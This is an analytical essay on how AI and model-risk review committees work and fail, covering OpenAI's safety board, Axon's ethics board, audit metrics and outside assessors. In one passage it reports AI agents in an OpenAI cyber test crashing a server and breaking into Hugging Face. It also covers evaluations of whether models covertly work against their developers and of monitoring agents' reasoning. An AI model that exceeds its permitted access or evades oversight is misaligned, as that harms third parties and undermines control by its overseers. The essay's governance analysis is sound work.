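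OpenAI's directors had trouble finding out what the safety board had decided. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. She found this out by asking for the documents, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* (2026). Altman also didn't tell the directors about the India test.

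People dispute whether a later model needed a review at all. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified in a recorded deposition for the trial that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Harrison Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (2026). She had checked with the general counsel, Jason Kwon, and found that "what Jason was saying and what Sam was saying were not the same thing", according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath that CEO Sam Altman* (2026).

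Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further, contending that Altman had released the model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. This is weaker evidence than Murati's testimony, because Molo was asking an expert witness to assume it was true. Murati's testimony establishes that Altman and Kwon told her different things, but not that the model was released without a review.

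Nobody has shown that skipping review of the India test or GPT-4 Turbo harmed anyone. According to the news site AIChief, Campbell said that the model in India posed no significant risk, but that it was important to set strong precedents before the technology became more powerful. David Schizer, the expert witness and a former dean of Columbia Law School, made a similar point about GPT-4 Turbo, telling the court that a board could not accept a release without review even if the model turned out to be safe, Piedmont Exedra reported.

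Schizer was working for Musk's side at $1,500 an hour, but the argument is good. If one model in fifty has a serious fault that a review would catch, a company that skips reviews will release a model without such a fault 49 times out of 50, and each success will make the next review look less necessary. Reviews do take time, and a company could reasonably exempt a minor update. But the safety board should decide which updates are minor, or the company should write the exemption down beforehand. A chief executive who wants to launch a model shouldn't be the one to announce that it is exempt.

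The greater damage was to trust inside OpenAI. In November 2023, the directors fired Altman for not being "consistently candid". Toner later said that all four who voted to fire him had concluded they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us", according to Fortune (2024). Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board had also "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT without any communication with the board (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026)).

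Altman returned five days after the board fired him. Most of OpenAI's employees had threatened to leave, and Microsoft had offered to hire them. Toner and Tasha McCauley left the board. Murati, despite her complaints, had wanted Altman to stay because she thought OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". The directors had the strongest formal power a board can have over a chief executive, but they couldn't keep him out. This may be partly because they gave employees and investors so little explanation for the firing.

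In December 2023, OpenAI created its Safety Advisory Group, which would send its reports to the company's leaders and its board at the same time (ETV Bharat). This addresses what went wrong with the GPT-4 enhancements, because the board doesn't have to rely on the chief executive's summary, but it doesn't help if a model never reaches the group.

Altman rejected the testimony that depicted him as dishonest, telling the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," according to CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026). Windows Central reported that OpenAI's lead counsel had earlier disputed the account of the India test. Altman's critics also have interests of their own, since Musk owns a competitor, Zilis works for one of Musk's companies, and Murati now runs another AI company.

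The jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict concerned his claim that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, so it doesn't settle who was right about the safety board. The best-supported claim is that Microsoft ran the India test before the review, since the company eventually confirmed it. Murati's account of GPT-4 Turbo is the next best supported, because she gave it under oath and it reflected badly on a chief executive she had wanted to keep.

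### Google's council and Axon's ethics board

Google announced an outside council on AI ethics in March 2019. Its eight members were to meet four times that year and advise the company on subjects such as facial recognition, but had no power over any product. Thousands of Google employees objected to one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Another member withdrew. Google closed the council after nine days, before it had met, saying that it could not work as intended in the circumstances and that the company would find other ways to get outside opinions. Google lost the council's advice, but no product or revenue.

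Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, had an AI ethics board. In 2019 the board advised against putting facial recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. In 2022 the board voted eight to four against a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a plan to develop the drones for schools. Nine of the board's twelve members resigned. Smith paused the project, and Axon later set up a new advisory council. Smith said that the announcement was meant to start a public discussion and that the members had left before the company could answer their questions.

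The resignations probably did more to stop the drones than the vote had. Advisory board members can always resign publicly, and a company that recruited them for credibility has reason to fear that. But members can use this threat only once, and it works only if the company cares about bad publicity.

### Five kinds of failure

These committees failed in different ways, and a remedy for one kind of failure may do nothing for another.

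| Failure | Example | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody asked the committee | OpenAI released ChatGPT without communicating with its directors, according to Zilis. | A release process that technicians can't complete without a recorded approval |
| Someone asked too late | Microsoft began the India test first, and the safety board approved it afterwards. | A rule that any test on the public counts as a release |
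| Someone overruled the committee | Axon announced drones for schools weeks after its board had voted against a smaller trial. | Written reasons from a named executive, which the board sees before any announcement |
| The committee had wrong information | Altman reportedly told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three enhancements, when it had approved one. | Approval records that go straight from the reviewers to the directors |
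| The committee had no power to refuse | Google's council could only have given advice. | A charter that makes the committee's consent necessary for named decisions |

Organisations often respond to a scandal by rewriting the charter, which mainly helps with the last kind of failure. A stronger charter would have done little for OpenAI's directors, who could already fire the chief executive. They needed accurate information a year earlier, when they could still have dealt with GPT-4 features one at a time.

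Some cases involve more than one failure. Axon's board had no power to refuse the drones, so Smith didn't have to formally overrule it. A right to written reasons would have slowed him down and a veto would have stopped him, but few companies would give outsiders a veto over their products. If The New Yorker's account is right, Microsoft both went ahead without the safety board and ignored OpenAI's advice. A joint board can't do much about a partner that already has the model on its servers, unless the contract lets the other company cut off access.

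JPMorgan's case doesn't fit the table well. The Model Review Group had wrong information about the pricing software but learned this before approving the model. The office asked for approval in time, nobody overruled the reviewers, and they had the power to refuse. They gave way under pressure and then didn't check whether the office had met their condition. If the approval had expired after, say, 30 days unless the office had automated the calculation, the old model would have come back at the beginning of March, weeks before Drew stopped the trading.

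## How can you tell whether a committee has real power?

The Federal Reserve and the OCC wrote in 2011 that effective challenge depends on "a combination of incentives, competence, and influence". Levonian (2012) added in *Op Risk Squared*, a speech to banks' operational risk managers, that when challenge fails, one of the three is generally missing. You can rarely tell from a charter which one. JPMorgan's reviewers and the joint safety board of Microsoft and OpenAI both looked sound on paper, so an auditor, regulator or new director has to ask what happens in practice.

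### Influence

Influence is the easiest of the three to test. An auditor at the bank with the loan model can ask an engineer to try to release a version that the committee hasn't approved. If the software allows the release, the committee's approval depends on staff remembering to seek it. There is usually an emergency route around the check, so the auditor should also ask how often staff used it last year. Two uses may be fine, but forty would mean it has become a routine way to release models.

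A refusal should stand until the committee lifts it. Some refusals lapse after a few months, and some owners take the same model to a different committee or bring it back as a "pilot". The auditor can check whether any of the last five models the committee refused is now running, even under a different name.

An auditor can ask who is able to overrule the committee, and ask to see the record of the last time it happened. If a committee has sat for five years and nobody can find such a record, it may never have refused anything a powerful person wanted, or people may be overruling it in private. Interviewing a few model owners and validators separately will usually show which is true. OpenAI's chief executive, for example, can reject the advice of the company's Safety Advisory Group, but outsiders don't know how often that has happened.

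### Incentives

Independence is one way to give people good reasons to object. Levonian also mentioned pay, performance standards and culture, and warned that "it's hard for good controls to overcome bad culture."

It is easy to check whether committee members' pay discourages them from refusing a model. Suppose a bank's finance director sits on the committee and $40,000 of the director's bonus depends on loan growth. Refusing a loan model could cost the director the whole amount this year. If the director approves the model and it fails in three years, the bank will already have paid the bonus. An outsider can read every voting member's bonus terms, and ask whom the bank has promoted and what those people had refused. One promotion proves little, but staff will notice if the members who object are never promoted.

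Bonus terms matter less at an AI company whose staff hold shares, because a successful launch can raise the value of those shares. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists holding no equity in the company as one of the things that make an outside evaluator independent. Most employees on an internal safety committee presumably do hold equity, which is a good reason to include some members from outside the company.

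A committee's power also depends on who appoints its members and who can remove them. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, from 2025, reports that the leadership of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group rotates on one-year terms, which the company said would balance continuity with fresh perspectives. New leaders do bring fresh perspectives, but a leader who will need another job at the company within a year has a reason not to make enemies. A longer fixed term that only the directors could cut short would be safer.

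OpenAI's directors have conflicts of interest too. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, reported in September that Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, was the only director of the nonprofit who did not also sit on the board of the business. The agreements with the two attorneys general require a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board by late October 2026. Two newer directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that OpenAI features on its website as customers. They could have to decide whether to delay a model that their own companies are waiting for, though they may be willing to do so.

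### Competence and evidence

Competent members can still make bad decisions if the evidence reaches them late or comes only from people who want the launch. Suppose the bank's validators need 30 days to run a new test. If the committee receives its papers 60 days before the planned launch, members can ask for the test without delaying it. If the papers arrive 10 days before, the same request delays the launch by 20 days, and members will ask for fewer tests. An outsider can check the last ten proposals, comparing the date the committee received its papers with the planned launch date.

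A committee that only hears about models near their release can also miss earlier problems. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a cybersecurity test on 27 June 2026, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests three days later, and the agents then broke into Hugging Face. The group could not find out whether anyone had told the Safety and Security Committee about the earlier failures. If nobody had, the directors' power to delay a release could not help, because the damage came before any release.

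A committee also needs to be able to commission its own tests. An outsider can ask for an example of a test that the committee ordered against the owner's wishes, and who paid for it. If the money comes from the owner's budget, the owner can claim it can't afford the test. *Not For Private Gain* found no public evidence that OpenAI's nonprofit has any staff dedicated to overseeing the business, although the agreements require the business to supply the people and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs.

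Few people combine competence, influence and good incentives. Levonian pointed out that developers are often best placed to test a model because they have the competence and usually the influence, though their incentives may be weaker. An outside director tends to have good incentives but know too little about the model. A committee can bring such people together to make up for what each lacks, provided that an independent reviewer checks the developers' tests and the outsiders have a vote.

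### Five measures

An organisation can also count what its committee does:

| Measure | What to count | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Proposals that the committee refused or deferred, as a share of all proposals | Owners may not submit bad proposals to a strict committee. |
| Conditions closed on time | Conditions that owners met by the original deadline, as a share of those that have fallen due | Extensions make late repairs look punctual. |
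| Expired acceptances still open | Models running on a risk acceptance that is past its date | Staff may renew them all in the week before the count. |
| Overrides | Decisions that someone more senior reversed, with the reasons | Zero may mean that people overrule the committee off the record. |
| Time from order to stop | Minutes from the order to the model's last live decision | It leaves out the time before anyone gave the order. |

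The second measure depends heavily on how staff calculate it. Suppose the committee attached 40 conditions to its approvals last year and 30 have fallen due. Owners have met 24 of those, but only 15 by the original deadline. The bank can truthfully report that owners have met 80% of due conditions, even though they met only 50% on time.

The number of expired risk acceptances still open is probably the most useful measure, because it should be zero and anyone can check it without technical knowledge. If three acceptances expired in March and the models are still running unchanged in June, nobody has taken responsibility for those risks for three months.

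Outsiders can sometimes check whether a company meets its deadlines. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises to review the document at least once a year, and it intended to update it before any model reached the Critical level. Not For Private Gain noted in September that the April 2025 text was still in place, although OpenAI had by then classed Astra as Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI may have reviewed the text without changing it, and it had announced in August that an update was coming. But in September the framework still specified no safeguards for Critical models, the most dangerous class.

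An organisation that is slow to order a stop, as OpenAI was in September, can still record a short time between the order and the stop. Committees should therefore also measure the time from the first alert to the stop.

### Sixty approvals out of sixty

The refusal rate is the figure journalists and directors are most likely to ask for, but it is easy to misread. A committee that refuses nothing may be a rubber stamp, or it may have received no bad proposals. Suppose the bank's committee approved all 60 proposals it considered last year. If only 2% of proposals are bad, a committee that refuses every bad one still has about a 30% chance (0.98^60) of approving all 60. If 10% are bad, the chance is about 0.2% (0.9^60).

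An outsider might start out thinking that the committee is equally likely to be strict or to approve everything. After the 60 approvals, the outsider should put the chance that it is strict at about 23% if 2% of proposals are bad, and at about 0.2% if 10% are. The same record is therefore weak evidence that the committee approves everything if the bank's developers are careful, but almost conclusive if they are careless. If 2% of proposals are bad, a strict committee's chance of an unbroken record of approvals falls below 5% only after 149 proposals, which would take about four years at 36 a year.

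The share of bad proposals is usually unknown, and the committee affects it. Owners who expect a refusal will repair a weak model or drop it, so a strict committee may see fewer bad proposals than a lenient one and refuse fewer. A high refusal rate isn't clearly good either, because the bank's developers may be careless, or the committee may refuse harmless scheduling tools to look tough and then approve the loan model. Publishing a target for refusal rates would encourage committees to refuse harmless tools.

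Counting only formal requests for delay can understate a committee's influence, as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee shows. In 2025, Kolter would not discuss the committee's record. In 2026, according to Not For Private Gain, he testified in court that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that on many other occasions the committee had asked for more information or data before its final review, which also ended up delaying the model.

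This is the best public evidence that the committee has some power. Counting only the two formal requests would understate its influence, because its requests for data also slowed releases. But Kolter said the committee had met no pushback, so it may never have delayed a model that executives badly wanted to release. Outsiders can't tell without knowing which models were involved.

### Better evidence than a refusal rate

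An audit of past approvals tests the committee's judgement directly. If six of the 60 models the bank's committee approved were bad, outside validators who re-examined 20 at random would have a 92% chance of finding at least one, assuming they recognise a bad model when they see it. If only one was bad, the chance would be one in three. The auditors are more likely to find bad models if they choose high-tier ones and those whose owners were in the greatest hurry. They should judge each approval on what the committee could have known at the time, because a model that failed in an unforeseeable recession may still have been a reasonable approval.

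Test submissions are a faster way to judge a committee than its record of ordinary approvals. Internal auditors write a proposal with a fault in it, such as a loan model whose test data leave out the self-employed, and send it through the normal process. If they do this five times, a committee that catches 80% of such faults has a 94% chance of catching at least three, while one that catches 20% has a 6% chance. Five planted faults are therefore more informative than 60 ordinary approvals. ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover testers had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past US airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, which nobody could have learned from the number of weapons the screeners had confiscated.

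Testing a committee with planted faults can take up weeks of validators' time on a model that doesn't exist, and members may resent the exercise. Someone outside the process, such as the head of internal audit, has to keep a list of the fake proposals and make sure none goes into service. The most informative test may be for auditors to put a clear warning in the validation report and check whether it reaches the committee intact. If the committee's papers mention only "some limitations", the bank has found a serious weakness, though the members have done nothing wrong.

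A log of changes made before approval would show influence that a count of refusals misses. If the loan model arrived without a lending cap and the committee had one added, the committee reduced the bank's expected loss by $3 million a year without refusing anything. The log needs each version of the proposal, the date, and the name of whoever asked for the change. Owners may learn to leave out a safeguard they always meant to include, so that they can agree to add it in the meeting. An auditor can usually detect this from the developers' earlier drafts.

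### Whether bad news reaches the committee

All of this assumes that somebody tells the committee when a model misbehaves. Staff are more likely to report problems if they think it is safe, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 has made some staff doubt that it is.

The three fired researchers were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that investigated the attack on Hugging Face. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI gave only one reason for firing him, the way he had communicated with METR, and gave it verbally and without details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed OpenAI had fired him for warning, over several months, that it was losing the ability to monitor what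 its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he talked too much to outside safety groups. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied.

OpenAI rejects this. Its research leaders wrote that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", in a statement printed in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They also referred to a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described, and said that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns and generally keeps employment matters private.

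Outsiders can't settle who is right. A company must be able to dismiss staff, including safety staff, who mishandle secrets, and a fair investigation could look much like this from outside. But if Korbak's account of the meeting is accurate, OpenAI handled his dismissal badly even if it had a good reason, because colleagues who don't know what he did can't tell what to avoid. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the researchers' open letter asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. Mowshowitz, who is critical of the company, points out that it would have said so whether or not it meant it.

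A loss of confidence can make it much less likely that anyone reports a fault. Suppose four people know about a fault, and each has a 50% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 94%. If the dismissals lower each person's chance to 20%, the chance that at least one reports it falls to 59%. In practice people talk to each other, so if one decides to keep quiet the others may too, and the fall could be larger.

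The researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's directors, the Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group, among others. The Safety and Security Committee could ask for the evidence behind the dismissals, which OpenAI can share with its directors without publishing it. It could also require managers to consult it before dismissing anyone who reports to it on safety. This would delay some justified dismissals by a few days, which seems a small drawback. The committee could also count how many concerns staff bring directly to it each month. If that number fell sharply after October, the directors should worry, regardless of what the researchers did.

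### Outside assessors

Outside assessors with access to a company's systems could give a committee a second source of bad news. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit such assessors, and Sam Altman spoke of "employee-like access".

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing what was redacted. Two other partners have more limited arrangements. One of them, SecureBio, which studies biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish.

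METR's earlier *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's finding that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. That reason is plausible, but a company could also give it for redacting details that were merely embarrassing.

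METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A committee would want to hear this kind of disagreement, because a threshold only helps if someone independent can say that the company has reached it.

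OpenAI's programme is narrower. In November it signed METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all organisations that study the safety or inner workings of AI models. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI examining whether models could covertly work against their developers. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

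Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, the assessors must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the assessors can see the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that embedded assessments have no settled standards, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Still, after the October dismissals, an employee with bad news is the least likely to want OpenAI told first. The rule that OpenAI must be told probably does more harm than any of the redactions.

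Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can often approve individual members of the assessors' teams. The magazine's publisher has sued OpenAI. Companies have some reason to vet people who will see their most valuable secrets, but a committee would not count as independent at a bank if the model's owner had approved each member.

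Mowshowitz notes that none of these first assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Transluce's comes closest. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow it in early 2027 with a study of about eight weeks that would include how test results inform decisions to release a model. That study could show outsiders whether a bad test result has ever stopped a release.

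The problem is older than these programmes. Outside evaluators of dangerous capabilities often get limited access, limited information and little time (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). That delay is sensible for a security hole, but it would be more reassuring if the assessors sent the same findings to the Safety and Security Committee on the first day. This would also give the directors some of the staff work they seem to lack.

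### How review turns into ritual

A committee can pass many of these tests at first and still decline into routine. Two well-known studies explain how this happens, and neither attributes it mainly to dishonesty.

*The Audit Society* (1997), by the accounting professor Michael Power, examined the spread of auditing through British hospitals, universities and government in the 1980s and 1990s. Power argued that auditors usually can't check the work itself, so they check the systems meant to control it. Organisations respond by producing whatever an auditor can inspect. In some, the paperwork has little to do with the work, and staff carry on as before. In others, staff change the work to make it easier to audit, which may make it worse. When auditors miss a failure, people usually ask for more auditing and seldom ask whether the existing auditing was any use.

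A model risk committee could easily become a ritual too. After a bad model gets through, the bank might add ten questions to the form. Owners would learn which answers pass, and soon everybody would have a complete file and less time to look at the model. Power's argument is mostly conceptual, and he didn't measure how much harm the rituals did or compare them with having no audits. Some paperwork is also worth having, such as a signed risk acceptance. But his account is a reason to prefer planted faults and repeated tests to checking whether the files are complete.

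In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan examined NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986 and killed its crew of seven. A rubber seal in a booster rocket had failed in cold weather. NASA had one of the most demanding review processes anywhere, with several levels of formal meetings at which engineers attacked each other's evidence, and Vaughan concluded that managers had mostly followed the rules. In 1981, engineers first found a seal damaged by hot gas. The shuttle had come back safely, so they analysed the damage and classed it as an acceptable risk. Later flights brought somewhat worse damage, and each time they compared it with what they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance".

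On the night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C). NASA managers attacked their data, which were thin. Thiokol's managers asked for a break, overruled their engineers and approved the launch. The presidential commission on the accident found that the officials who made the final decision hadn't known about the original recommendation. The commission put more weight than Vaughan did on schedule pressure and on managers who kept problems to themselves. Both accounts fit the facts fairly well, but they call for different remedies. Protecting people who object would help against pressure, though it would do much less where nobody objects because everybody has got used to the fault.

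Vaughan's account also explains why engineers with a justified worry can lose the argument in a rigorous review. NASA's reviews favored quantitative evidence, but the engineers had only a strong suspicion and a few data points. OpenAI's testers were in a similar position before the GPT-4o update. A committee can guard against this by requiring the model's owner to show that it is safe, so that sparse data count against the launch.

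A committee should guard against gradual failure by comparing each fault with the original standard and counting how often it has waived the same condition. In July 1985, NASA placed a formal constraint on launches because of problems with the booster seals. A manager then waived it for every flight up to and including Challenger's last.

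## Is a committee the right body to hold these powers?

The NASA manager who kept waiving the launch constraint acted alone, and the Thiokol managers who overruled their engineers acted as a group. Neither arrangement stopped the launch, so it isn't obvious that these powers are safer with a committee than with one person. An organisation could give them to a single executive, a committee of managers, a committee of directors or an outside body.

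### Four possible holders

The table compares the four in their usual form. A careful organisation could improve on most of the entries.

| Holder | Speed | Expertise | Independence | Does a named person answer for the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One executive, such as a chief risk officer | Hours | One person's, plus that of their staff | Weak if the chief executive sets their pay and can dismiss them | Yes |
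| Management committee | Days, or up to a month between meetings | Usually the broadest | Limited, because members work with the model's owner | Only if the chair or another member signs |
| Board committee | Weeks or months | Often thin | Better, because most members have no other job at the company | The directors answer jointly |
| Outside body | Weeks, unless it has an emergency procedure | Varies, and depends on what the company discloses | Best, if the company can't cut its funding or replace its members | Rarely |

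An executive can decide quickly, but may not be senior enough to refuse anything important. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, collected data on 72 large listed US banks for 1995 to 2010. Counting each bank once a year, about 81% had a chief risk officer or equivalent, but only 40% gave that person executive rank, and only 21% had that officer among their five best-paid executives. An officer who earns much less than the head of trading will find it harder to win an argument with them.

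The same data show why board committees can struggle. In 69% of cases, the board committee overseeing risk had no independent member with any experience in banking or finance. The committees met about five times a year on average. If banks had this much trouble finding directors who understood banking, a hospital will probably have even more trouble finding directors who understand machine learning.

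The most developed outside body is Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on whether Facebook and Instagram should remove particular posts. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) described it as the only ethics board at an AI company whose decisions bind the company. Meta pays for the board through a trust, several years in advance, so that the company can't threaten to cut off funding after an unwelcome ruling. The budget was $20 million a year for 22 part-time members.

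An outside body like Meta's Oversight Board can bind a company only through a contract. If the company ignored a ruling, the worst legal consequence would be a claim for breach of that contract, and the model would still be running. The Oversight Board also gives its members eight weeks' notice of in-person meetings and normally at least two days' notice of remote ones. That is tolerable for a post that Meta can restore at any time, but too slow for a model that is harming people now.

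Schuett et al. expect few companies to accept a binding outside board, because it would take power away from them. A board of employees learns about problems more easily, since its members know whom to ask. But senior managers can disband it, and its members have little protection if they give unwelcome advice. Schuett et al. suggest that a board's charter should forbid removing members because of what they decide. The same rule would help any of the committees in the table.

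### The case against committees

Kovrr's *What an AI Risk Committee Can Do That a Manager Cannot* (2026) gives three arguments against committees. A committee that meets monthly can't approve software that changes weekly, so either it delays releases or staff find a way around it. A committee that reviews twelve systems in ninety minutes has seven and a half minutes for each and must rely on someone else's summary. And when nine people make a decision together, no one person has taken responsibility for it.

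Kovrr sells software for measuring AI risk and recommends it in the same article, which gives no figures on how often staff avoid committees. But committees do have limited time, and one like Michigan Medicine's can consider only about 36 proposals a year.

The complaint about responsibility is much older than AI. Many companies organise risk management in "three lines". The business manages its own risks, specialist risk staff support and challenge it, and internal auditors check both. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applies this model to AI companies and reviews the objections to it. One is that each line can assume another has dealt with a problem or, as two critics put it, "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". For much the same reason, Schuett advises against dividing ultimate responsibility for AI risk between executives, and wants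 a chief risk officer to be solely accountable for the process.

A committee can make it harder to hold any one person responsible for a bad approval. Suppose a committee of nine approves a loan model that then refuses thousands of people who would have repaid. Each member can truthfully say that eight others agreed. The validators can say that they reported the fault, and the head of lending can say that the committee approved the model. The bank may conclude that its process failed and revise the approval form. An executive who had signed alone would find it harder to avoid explaining the decision.

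A committee can also make everyone else less careful. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier warn that teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they expect an ethics board to do it, which is dangerous if the board only has time for a quick check. But a single officer can have the same effect. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) cites research by Pernell, Jung and Dobbin on banks between 1995 and 2010, which found that hiring a chief risk officer led banks to take more risk with derivatives. Those researchers call this "moral licensing", meaning that people feel freer to take risks once they have done something responsible.

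### What several members add

The best reason to have a committee is that several people are harder to pressure than one. How much harder depends on the voting rule and on who the members are.

Suppose a chief executive wants to release a faulty model, and the pressure gives a single officer a 30% chance of approving it. If each member of a five-person committee had the same chance of giving way and decided independently, a majority would approve the model only about 16% of the time, because at least three members would have to give way. But if each person had a 60% chance of giving way, the committee would approve the model 68% of the time, and a single officer would be slightly safer. With independent votes, the committee is safer than a single officer only if each member is more likely to refuse than to approve.

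Requiring unanimous approval protects better against pressure, because a single member can block a model by holding out. Even the five weak members would then approve the faulty model only 8% of the time. But one mistaken member can also block a good model. If each member wrongly opposes a sound model 5% of the time, the five would block 23% of sound models, compared with about 0.1% under majority voting. Unanimity therefore suits the few models that could do serious harm, but not models for tasks like scheduling.

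These figures are valid only if the members decide independently, and they often don't. If all five report to the chief executive who wants the release, the chief executive may be able to persuade them all with one phone call. The committee would then be as easy to pressure as a single officer, and would take longer to decide. A committee is harder to pressure if its members have different bosses, for example if one works for the finance director, another for the head of legal, and a third is a director from outside the company.

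A committee also leaves a record of disagreement. An executive who has doubts but approves a model anyway may never write them down. When one of nine members votes against, the minutes can show who objected and why, and a director or investigator can read them later. Kovrr argues that a log of rejected objections is better evidence of a working system than an empty log. Recording each member's vote by name also partly answers the complaint that nobody is responsible, whereas minutes that record only that the committee agreed protect everyone who was in the room.

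Staff may go around a single officer as well as a committee, unless the release software checks for an approval. A committee's slowness gives an engineer in a hurry more reason to do so, but an organisation can solve most of this problem by authorising someone to decide between meetings.

### Dividing the powers

Kovrr proposes keeping the committee but giving it different work. The committee would ban some uses, decide who must approve each kind of system, and track the total risk the organisation has accepted. Named people would approve individual systems. A ban applies without a meeting, including to cases that a veto would miss because they never reach the committee.

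Suppose staff at the bank propose 200 AI systems a year, and its committee has time to examine 36 of them properly. The committee could set three rules:

- No system may refuse a loan unless the applicant can appeal to a person.
- A named risk officer may approve any system whose expected harm is below a limit that the committee has set.
- Systems above the limit come to the committee.

If 10 systems a year exceed the limit, the committee has time left to re-examine 26 of the 190 that the officer dealt with, or about one in seven. If the officer had wrongly approved five of the 190, the committee would have about an even chance of finding at least one, which is enough to keep the officer careful. If the limit is so strict that 60 systems exceed it, the queue grows by 24 a year, and staff have a strong reason to describe a new system as something else. The committee should therefore adjust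 the limit based on how many systems fall on each side of it.

Between meetings, the officer should be able to refuse or stop any system alone, like the person on duty who handles emergency stops, but approve only those below the limit. A system's owner can take a wrongful refusal to the next meeting, whereas a wrongful approval may harm customers before anyone notices.

The officer also needs some protection. Schuett wants the chief risk officer to report to the board's risk committee as well as to the chief executive, so that a chief executive who overrules the officer can't keep the dispute from the directors. The UK rule that one senior manager answers for a bank's whole model risk framework fits this arrangement, because the manager can use committees but can't hand them the responsibility.

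A mixed design has weaknesses too. The officer may be too close to the business, as when Anthropic's safety officer also led its research. Owners will try to get their systems just under the limit. If a system below the limit does harm, the officer can blame the limit and the committee can blame the officer. The bank should therefore write down in advance that the officer answers for the approval and the committee's chair for the limit.

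Schuett, Reuel and Carlier would probably object to taking most releases away from the committee. They regard the decision to release a model as one of the most important opportunities to reduce its risks, and would like an ethics board to take part. Kovrr thinks approving releases is the one power a committee can't exercise well. The disagreement is mostly about how many decisions a committee would have to make. A hospital that takes on 200 tools a year can't send each one to a committee, but a company that releases a few major models a year, each to millions of people, easily can.

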